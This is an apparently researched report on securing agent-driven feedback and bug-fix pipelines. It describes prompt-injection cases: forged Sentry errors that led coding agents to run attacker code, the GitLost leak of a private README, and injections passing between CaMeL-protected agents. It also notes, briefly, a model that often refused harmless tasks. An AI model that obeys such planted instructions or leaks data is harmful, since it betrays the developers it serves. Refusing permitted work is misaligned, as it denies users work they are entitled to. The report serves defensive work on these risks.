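A pipeline can also require proof of use, for example by ignoring complaints about a feature from accounts that have never opened it. This would stop a low-effort campaign, but some exchanges for fake app reviews have required reviewers to use an app for several minutes, and a script could probably simulate that use on a website.

Whether $400 is enough to deter an attacker depends on what they stand to gain. It would put off a bored vandal, but not a competitor hoping to waste three months of a small team's work. A false bug report or a prompt injection needs only one account, so the minimum cost is *p*, or $20.

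### Matching complaints to error logs

*Corroboration* means checking a complaint against evidence its author doesn't control, so anything attached to the complaint doesn't count. In May 2025, curl, an open-source tool for transferring data, received a report of a serious security flaw. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk in which Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, described the report. It included a demonstration of the attack and output from a debugger, but the debugger session was fake and the function it named didn't exist. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on it. Searching curl's code for the function's name would have exposed the report as fake in seconds.

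Error logs can work well against invented crashes. If 50 accounts say that an app crashes at checkout, the company should find those crashes in its logs. If it finds none, either the complaints are false or the crash reporting is broken. Posting more complaints wouldn't help an attacker, who would have to cause real crashes or forge the records.

Feature requests leave no error to look for, as with the missing tool in PostHog's August case. Usage data may help a little with some requests, for example by showing how many people give up at a confirmation screen, though fake accounts can inflate that number.

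For requests like these, the company could survey a random sample of its customers. This is harder to flood than a feedback channel because the company chooses whom to ask. If an app has 10,000 real customers and everyone surveyed replies, an attacker would need about 1,111 fake customers to make up a tenth of the answers. If only one in ten real customers replies but every fake one does, about 111 would be enough. At $20 each, those 111 would still cost more than $2,000, compared with $400 to reach the threshold of 20.

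Corroboration also fails when the complaint is true but the requested change is harmful. In the Django experiment, logs of rejected pages would have supported the complaint, and more complaints from honest users would have made the request to undo the security fix seem even more justified.

### When outsiders write the error log

A log is independent evidence only if the person complaining can't write to it, and often they can. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that cloud logs contain unaltered text chosen by visitors, including file names, request parameters and user-agent strings. It recommends assuming that an attacker can put any text into the logs an agent reads.

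Forging a whole error report can be just as easy. Sentry, a popular error-tracking service, gives each customer a key that lets its app send error reports. A website's code has to contain this key so that visitors' browsers can report crashes. Anyone can therefore copy the key and report crashes that never happened.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack in which researchers put instructions in such reports. This was a prompt injection rather than just a false bug report, because the forged errors contained instructions disguised as Sentry's own advice on fixing the problem. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with open errors, the agent fetched the forged one through Sentry's MCP server and ran the attacker's code with the developer's permissions. Tenet saw more than 100 agents act on forged errors in controlled tests and found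 2,388 organizations that were exposed to the attack, though not necessarily targeted by it.

The attack succeeded 85% of the time in controlled tests, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, and it worked even when the agents were told to ignore untrusted data. Tenet sells protection for agents, so it has a reason to make the threat sound large, but Sentry acknowledged the problem. Sentry declined to fix the underlying cause, calling it "technically not defensible", but added a filter for one specific piece of text.

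A forged error could also support a false complaint, even if it contains no instructions. In PostHog's composite example of a broken checkout, errors in 47 sessions backed up two customers' complaints. A script with a public key like Sentry's could send 47 matching errors in seconds, although it would have to fake any session recordings that the pipeline checks. The Tenet experiment didn't test this, and nobody else seems to have either. Faking evidence this way should be easier than hijacking an agent, because the forged error only has to look like an ordinary crash.

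Cleaning the text in a log removes only part of the danger. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which attackers sent a system crafted requests that left misleading entries in its records. Agents managing the system read these entries and damaged its security. A filter that took account of the records' structure blocked these attacks without hurting the agents' normal work. But cleaning up the wording of forged entries doesn't remove them, so a pipeline that counts errors would still count 500 forged crashes.

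*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of this kind of attack. A coding agent chooses software libraries by how often they have worked, so an attacker reports false failures for a secure library and false successes for a malicious one. The paper suggests checking whether a single customer or key accounts for most of the failures (e.g. 90%). This would catch a careless attacker, but not one who spreads the false reports over many accounts. The paper also suggests comparing the events an app sent with the events that arrived. This can expose tampering in transit, but it won't help if the attacker controls the sending device.

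A better rule would be to count the paying accounts that had an error, rather than the errors themselves. Five hundred forged crashes from one account would then count once, and faking 20 affected customers would cost *k* × *p* again. The company would need to confirm which account sent each error, which a public key can't do. It could also give more weight to errors on its own servers, because those at least require a real request. But an attacker can still send requests designed to fail, and some crashes happen only on the user's device, where the company has no independent record.

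### Reproducing the fault

When a company reproduces a bug, it runs its own product to see whether the fault exists, so an attacker can't pass this check with forged logs or extra accounts. The curl project asks people who report security flaws to include a *reproducer*, a script or small program that triggers the problem. An attacker could put harmful code in a reproducer, so the company should run it only on an isolated machine.

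Reproducing a fault doesn't show that it matters or that the suggested fix is safe. In November 2026, curl received 45 reports of security flaws from a scanner run by Anthropic, along with reproducers and many suggested fixes. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 of the 45 described real problems, but only five were vulnerabilities and the other 36 were "just bugs". Three more described no bug, and the last had the issue backwards. Its suggested fix would have replaced curl's correct behavior with the flaw it warned about. A pipeline that accepted that fix because it came with a detailed report could have created a vulnerability, even though the report wasn't an attack.

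Most app users can't write a reproducer, so an agent has to do it for them. This is harder when the fault is intermittent. Cash App's system stops after ten clean runs, but if a real fault appears in one run out of ten, and each run is independent, ten runs will miss it 35% of the time. Getting that below 5% would take 29 runs. A fault that appears only on one model of phone may never show up in the company's tests, however many times it runs them. So a failed reproduction is a good reason to hold back an automatic fix, but not to delete the complaint.

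### What happened at curl

curl's experience is the best-documented case of a project trying to limit a flood of plausible reports. It began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. By October 2024 it had received 477 and confirmed 73 of them, or 15.4%, according to Stenberg (2024), in *curl bug-bounty stats*. Less than a year later, the share was about 5%, and about 20% of submissions were what Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, called "AI slop". The project was getting about two reports a week, so it had to work through roughly ten weeks of them to find one real vulnerability.

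Stenberg tried several easy barriers first. A form asking reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banning people did little because they could open new accounts the next day. Publicly shaming them helped somewhat, but not enough. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports and moved them from HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, to GitHub.

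On 4 February, Stenberg posted that ending the payments might not make much difference. Three weeks later, in *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) reported that submissions had dropped substantially but suspected that the change of platform might be part of the reason. GitHub's reporting system lacked features the project needed, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports.

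Then the number of reports rose sharply, and their quality improved. The share that curl confirmed returned to about 15% or 16% (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Nearly every report now showed signs of AI use. By May the project was getting more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate (Stenberg, *Tag Archives*). At these rates, the team had to examine about six reports a week that turned out not to be vulnerabilities, up from about two in early 2025, though many of the newer ones described real bugs.

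Ending the payments therefore didn't keep the volume down, and it probably doesn't explain the better quality either. Stenberg informally polled people from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, and they reported the same trend, which suggests that better AI tools are the cause. Payment also can't fully explain the earlier surge in reports. Ruby, Node and Rails paid too, but HackerOne's figures showed that reports to those projects stayed flat or fell slightly.

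The project has since limited reports in other ways. In July 2026 it accepted security reports only from customers with paid support contracts. Since 26 October it has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public on GitHub, so that outsiders can help assess them, and has kept only the more serious ones private. Stenberg, in *Category Archives*, describes this as a way for an overloaded team to survive. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, so closing the channel entirely would have done more harm than good.

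Curl's experience shows how much work plausible reports create, even when nobody is attacking. Most of the people who sent junk seem to have wanted money, and there is no sign that curl's reporters were trying to get harmful code into the product. Taking away the money wouldn't discourage someone who wants a particular change to the code. The best reports curl receives now show signs of AI use too, which is another reason not to filter out machine-written reports.

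### What honest users lose

Stenberg said in his talk that every way to limit reports also makes reporting harder. At curl, most reports come from people who have never submitted one before, and many use pseudonyms. He argues that a reporter's identity doesn't matter if the problem is real. A pipeline that ignored new or anonymous accounts would lose many of the people curl relies on.

Counting only paying customers can also exclude genuine complaints. Suppose 5% of an app's users pay, and a fault affects 200 users at random. About ten of them will be paying customers, too few to meet a threshold of 20. If the fault is in the sign-up or payment page, the people it affects most may never become customers. Requiring proof of use can exclude genuine complaints too, because someone whose screen reader can't open a feature has no record of using it. The error log may not record the problem either,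 since the software is working as it was programmed to.

Charging for each report would shut out still more people. Stenberg rejected the idea for curl, partly because international payments take work to handle and partly because a fee would keep out some people who find real problems. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article suggests a $10 fee, with $20 back if the report is genuine. A reporter would have to be right half the time to break even. At curl's earlier confirmation rate of 15.4%, reporters would lose an average of about $7 per report.

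A company can reduce these drawbacks by using different checks for different complaints. If it can reproduce a fault, the reporter's age, spending and name no longer matter, and one report from a free user should be enough for a ticket. Checking for paying accounts and running random surveys make more sense for feature requests, because there is no fault to reproduce and the company needs to know how many people want the feature.

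### How the checks compare

In the table, "measured" means someone has tested the attack or collected data on what it takes to pass the check, though usually outside a feedback pipeline. "Inferred" means the result follows from how the check works, and "untested" means there is too little evidence to say.

| Check | Fake volume | False bug report | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count distinct accounts | Weak: phone verification costs about 10 cents on X (measured) | No help: one account is enough (inferred) | No help: one account is enough (inferred) |
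| Require old accounts | Weak: fake-star accounts on GitHub were about as old as others (measured) | Weak: needs one old account (inferred) | Weak: most attackers on GitHub had old accounts (measured) |
| Require a purchase | Costs at least *k* × *p*, unless accounts are stolen, shared or refunded (inferred) | Costs *p* once (inferred) | Costs *p* once (inferred) |
| Cap each account's influence | Makes accounts harder to reuse (inferred) | No help (inferred) | Slows repeated attempts if it limits the number of reports (inferred) |
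| Require proof of use | May stop lazy campaigns (untested) | Little help: the attacker studies the product anyway (inferred) | Little help: needs one active account (inferred) |
| Match to error logs | Good against invented crashes if outsiders can't write to the log; no help with feature requests (inferred) | Fails on true complaints (inferred); forged errors as support (untested) | Can make things worse: forged errors hijacked agents (measured) |
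| Reproduce the fault | Good against invented faults; no help with feature requests (inferred) | Good against invented faults; fails on true complaints with a harmful remedy (inferred) | Usually too late: the agent has already read the text (inferred) |
| Survey random customers | Needs many more fake accounts (inferred) | Little help: customers can't judge the code (inferred) | No help if an agent has already read the request (inferred) |

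## Which limits hold up once a hostile report reaches the agent?

The most reliable limits work even when the agent fails to recognize an attack. If the agent that reads public text has no passwords, can't change anything and can only fill in a short form, hostile text can do little more than make it fill in the form wrongly. This protection weakens when a coding agent needs the user's own words to understand a bug. The company then depends mostly on the person who reviews the patch, and there is little evidence on how often reviewers catch deliberately planted flaws.

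### Why a low success rate isn't enough

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports 949 prompt injection tests on each of five models. In each test, a group of agents working on an office, banking or travel task read material containing an attacker's instruction. Without added defenses, the attack succeeded in 36.1% of tests with GPT-4.1, an older model. Of the two strongest models tested, Claude Fable 5 followed the attack in 1.5% of tests and GPT-5.5 in none.

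No attack succeeded in 949 tests, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn against treating the result as immunity, because in a large public competition, stronger attacks that adapt to the target had some success against every leading model tested.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

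1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1.5% | 14% | 78% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts aren't independent. If the model reliably ignores a text, posting it 100 times gains little, while a text that works once may keep working. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers who reword their text until it works have defeated many published filters. Such trial and error is easier on GitHub, where attackers can often see how the agent responds, than in an app store, where they usually can't.

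Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user didn't specify an action and left the agent to follow whatever instructions the material contained. A coding agent told to resolve the latest tickets has a similarly open-ended task.

### Separating the agent that reads from the agent that acts

Suppose a payment app company wants agents to act on its app store reviews. A reading agent receives one review at a time. It has no tools, passwords or internet access, and it must answer with four fields: one of 12 product areas, one of four report types, a severity from 1 to 4, and one of ten app versions. An ordinary program discards any answer with a value outside those options. Even someone who fully controls the reading agent can therefore only choose among 12 × 4 × 4 × 10 = 1,920 answers.

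The program counts matching answers from different accounts and opens a ticket when there are 20. A coding agent then receives a ticket such as "withdrawals, bug, severity 2, version 5.3, 20 accounts". The agent works in a sandbox, where it can read the code but not the reviews, and can't contact outside sites. When it finishes, another program opens at most one pull request, and a person decides whether to merge it. Only the release job holds the publishing keys. It runs on merged code and, unlike Cline's release job, shares no cache with the agents.

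Suppose a fraudster posts a review that complains about the withdrawal limit and also orders the agent to reveal its passwords and treat the complaint as an emergency. In the worst case, the reading agent obeys. It has no passwords to reveal, and if it writes anything besides the four fields, the program discards the answer. But it can label the review as a severity 1 bug in withdrawals, and the program will accept that label because it is valid.

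If the fraudster does this from 20 accounts, the company gets a well-formed but false ticket. The coding agent searches the withdrawal code for a fault that doesn't exist, and may give up or change something anyway. The ticket doesn't mention the limit, so the fraudster has only a small chance of getting it removed. They can still waste computing time and a reviewer's attention, and push a real problem down the queue.

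The four fields also discard most of what honest users write. For example, they can't record that transfers fail when the recipient's name contains an apostrophe. An employee could read the reviews and add that detail to the ticket, which is safer but brings back some of the work the company wanted to automate. If the reading agent writes a summary instead, an attacker can use it to send text to the coding agent. Error messages create the same problem when they can include text from visitors, so the coding agent should get only counts and code locations from the logs.

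### Design patterns and Meta's rule of two

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the principle this pipeline follows: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six designs that apply the principle to different degrees. In the strictest, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In another, the agent commits to a plan before it reads any outside material.

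Their design for an agent that compares products resembles the reading agent above. A separate model call sorts each review into fixed categories, such as "easy to use", and another step adds up the results. A hostile review can be sorted into every category, but so can an ordinary glowing review, and neither can affect how the system reads the others.

In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose for coding agents, the agent sees outside code and documentation only as a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most. This removes all explanations and examples, so an agent that fixes bugs from user reports could hardly work that way. The researchers argue from how their designs work and don't measure how much usefulness an agent loses under them.

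Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits an agent to at most two of three properties in one session: it reads untrusted text, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, or it can change things or communicate with outsiders. If it needs all three, it needs human supervision or another reliable check. A coding agent that reads raw complaints, works on private code and opens pull requests has all three.

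The internal coding agent in Meta's example keeps the access and the power to make changes, and filters out material from untrusted authors. A feedback pipeline can't filter this way, because its purpose is to read what strangers write. It can split the properties between two agents, as in the payment app example. But the rule applies to each session separately, and a hostile instruction can pass from one agent to the next.

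### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, enforces the separation with software. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model sees only the trusted request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the company's rules before using a tool. If the request is to send a summary of today's reviews to the product team, a hostile review can distort the summary but can't add a step that emails it to someone else.

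Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one runs CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. Neither agent changed its plan, but the coordinating agent put the summary into its message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the data to the outside address.

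A triage agent that writes tickets for a coding agent creates the same vulnerability. Peters-Gill and colleagues removed it by splitting each message between agents into instructions and data. The instructions can't depend on anything a tool returned, and the model that plans the receiving agent's work can't see the data. No attacks succeeded against this version, called multi-CaMeL, on any of the five models. When CaMeL ran separately on each agent, 0.2% of attacks succeeded on average, all through messages between agents.

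The protection reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed:

| Model | Industrial tasks, no CaMeL | Industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL | Office, banking and travel tasks, no CaMeL | Office, banking and travel tasks, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
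| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 7.2% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the performance loss modest for the strongest models. That seems to understate the loss for GPT-5.5, which completed almost a quarter fewer of the office, banking and travel tasks. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in that set. After the researchers excluded refusals, its success rate on the remaining 45 tasks fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

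Most of the losses occurred because the agent had to write its plan before it saw any data. Debugging might suffer more, because each step depends on the result of the last one, but neither set of tasks tested this. CaMeL is also much slower than simple filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

CaMeL stops hostile text from choosing the agent's actions, but the text can still influence what those actions contain, such as the wording of an email or the code in a patch. If a model in a feedback pipeline reads a complaint and writes the fix, CaMeL could ensure that the pipeline opens one pull request and does nothing else, but it couldn't ensure that the patch is safe. A false bug report could therefore lead to a harmful patch without any action that CaMeL would block. The company could still use CaMeL's record of where data came from to block automatic merging of any patch based on public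 text.

Coding agents also need to run commands, which are harder to restrict than a tool that only sends email. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified CaMeL-style check on shell commands and found that it didn't clearly reduce successful attacks. Neither did Progent, another system that limits an agent's privileges, and it cut useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The tests used adapted versions of both systems, so they don't establish how well the originals work, but a team that copies only part of CaMeL shouldn't expect its full protection.

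### How GitHub limits what an agent can write

GitHub has built similar limits into Agentic Workflows, which runs agents inside its CI system. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design that assumes a hostile instruction may take over the agent. The agent can read a project but can't write to it directly. It has no passwords, because separate programs hold them and connect the agent to the model and other tools.

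To post a comment or open a pull request, the agent submits a proposed change, which waits until the agent has finished. Other programs then check whether the team allows that type of change and whether the agent has exceeded the team's limit, such as three pull requests per run. They also remove passwords and unwanted links. A separate job with write access then makes the remaining changes.

The system cleans the text of an issue before the agent reads it. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, it converts HTML tags into harmless text, replaces links to unapproved sites and cuts off very long input. This removes some places to hide instructions, but one written in plain English would still reach the agent.

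GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes another agent that checks the first agent's output for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious patches before any change takes effect. If it finds any of these, or if the check itself fails, the system blocks all the changes from that run. Both agents use the same AI engine by default, so the same text might fool them both. Similar checks missed many planted flaws in the experiments on false bug reports.

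These limits still allow nuisance attacks. A cap of three pull requests per run doesn't cap the total, so someone who opens 50 issues could trigger up to 150 pull requests if each issue starts a run. And if one run handles many reports, an attacker might submit one designed to set off the threat check, which would block the changes for all the others.

In July 2026, researchers at the security company Noma Labs showed that a workflow could also leak private information. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* describes their attack, GitLost. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue, and it could read the organization's public and private repositories. The researchers opened a public issue that looked like a routine request from sales management. The agent followed the request and posted the contents of a private project's README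 file in a public comment. GitHub's safeguards had stopped earlier versions of the attack, but a version with slightly different wording got past them.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the problem to the workflow's settings, while Noma argues that no code fix exists, according to The Next Web's *'GitLost'*. Both views are reasonable. The team had allowed the agent to read private files and post public comments, so each action was permitted on its own. A password filter would not have blocked an ordinary README. But the agent had all three properties in Meta's rule, and the attack would have failed if the workflow could read only the public repository. GitHub had said in March it planned to add controls based on whether a repository is public and who wrote the material.

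### How much a reviewer can catch

None of these limits guarantees that a patch is safe, so a lot depends on the person who merges it. Nobody seems to have measured how many planted flaws reviewers catch in a queue of agent-written fixes. The closest evidence comes from the experts who examined the 51 false bug reports, but they knew the reports were attacks.

Careful review is harder when there are many pull requests. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, note that human review capacity hasn't grown as fast as the amount of code agents produce. A reviewer with two hours a day can spend 15 minutes on each of eight pull requests, but only three minutes on each of 40. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, though they don't measure how often. Capping the number of open pull requests would protect the reviewer's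 time, but false reports could then fill slots needed for real fixes.

Many agent-written patches are poor even when nobody is attacking. Koech, Adam and colleagues (2026) ran *Phoenix*, a system of agents, on 42 real issues from 14 open-source projects. By their measure, none of the patches broke anything that had worked before, but about half put generic code in invented locations and didn't fix the reported bug. So passing tests don't prove that a patch does what the ticket asks, let alone that it is safe. Phoenix never merges its own patches and can't change the files that control CI, and a feedback pipeline could copy both of these simple limits.

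AI reviewers can take over only part of this work. Zhang and colleagues turned issues human reviewers had raised into tests, and found that four AI review tools together solved only about 40% of them. The tools also noticed things the human reviewers hadn't mentioned, so using both kinds of reviewer should catch more than either alone.

A warning from an AI reviewer helps only if someone acts on it. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined about 54,700 comments by AI reviewers on popular Python projects. Developers left 15,652 unresolved, and only 1,056 of those received a reply. Developers may have deliberately ignored many of the others, since incorrect suggestions were among the most common reasons given in the replies. They were more likely to act on comments that included a ready-made code change, and less likely to act on long or complex ones.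 A warning that a patch removes an old security check may be easy to ignore, because it needs some explanation and may not include a code change if the right response is to reject the patch.

A reviewer judging a patch from a feedback pipeline needs to see the agent's summary and the original posts, including any hidden text. The reviewer also needs to know which accounts wrote the posts and whether the company reproduced the fault. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent is authorized to take, and tells companies to verify on whose behalf it acts. An agent in a feedback pipeline may be acting on behalf of a stranger who posted feedback.

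The pull request should also list any protective code it changes, such as login checks, spending limits or input filters. Ordinary software could identify some of this code from the project's history. In the Django experiment, it could have traced the deleted lines to a security fix, so the reviewer would have known what the check was for. The company could then require approval from someone who knows that part of the code. This would help against attempts to undo known fixes, but not against new flaws or the removal of a check whose purpose nobody recorded.

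### Releasing in stages and rolling back

A company can limit the damage from a bad patch by releasing it to a few users first. If an app has a million users and a patch that breaks checkout goes to 1% of them, the patch affects at most 10,000 people before the company withdraws it. This works well for changes that cause crashes or make real users complain, such as the removal of a popular feature at the request of fake customers.

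It works much less well for a planted security flaw, which may cause no trouble until someone exploits it. Removing the Django check would even pass a test like PostHog's, which measures whether the reported fault has stopped, because the site would no longer reject the pages.

A slower release helps against such flaws if someone uses the extra time to review the patch again. The company could keep any patch that touches protective code at 1% for a week while a security specialist reads it, though users with a genuine problem would also have to wait. An attacker may still get the patch before the full release. If the company picks the first 1% of accounts at random, an attacker with 100 accounts has a 63% chance of getting the new version on at least one of them, compared with 1% for someone with a single account.

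Rolling back a release restores the old code, but it can't recover stolen data or money. The company also has to replace any passwords and keys that the bad version could have exposed. For a phone app, the company may have to wait for users to install another update, unless it built in a way to switch the change off remotely.

Attackers could also exploit automatic rollback. If the pipeline withdraws a release whenever 20 accounts complain about it, an attacker could bring back a fixed security flaw by using 20 accounts to complain about the release that fixed it. The company should require a person to approve the rollback of any security fix.
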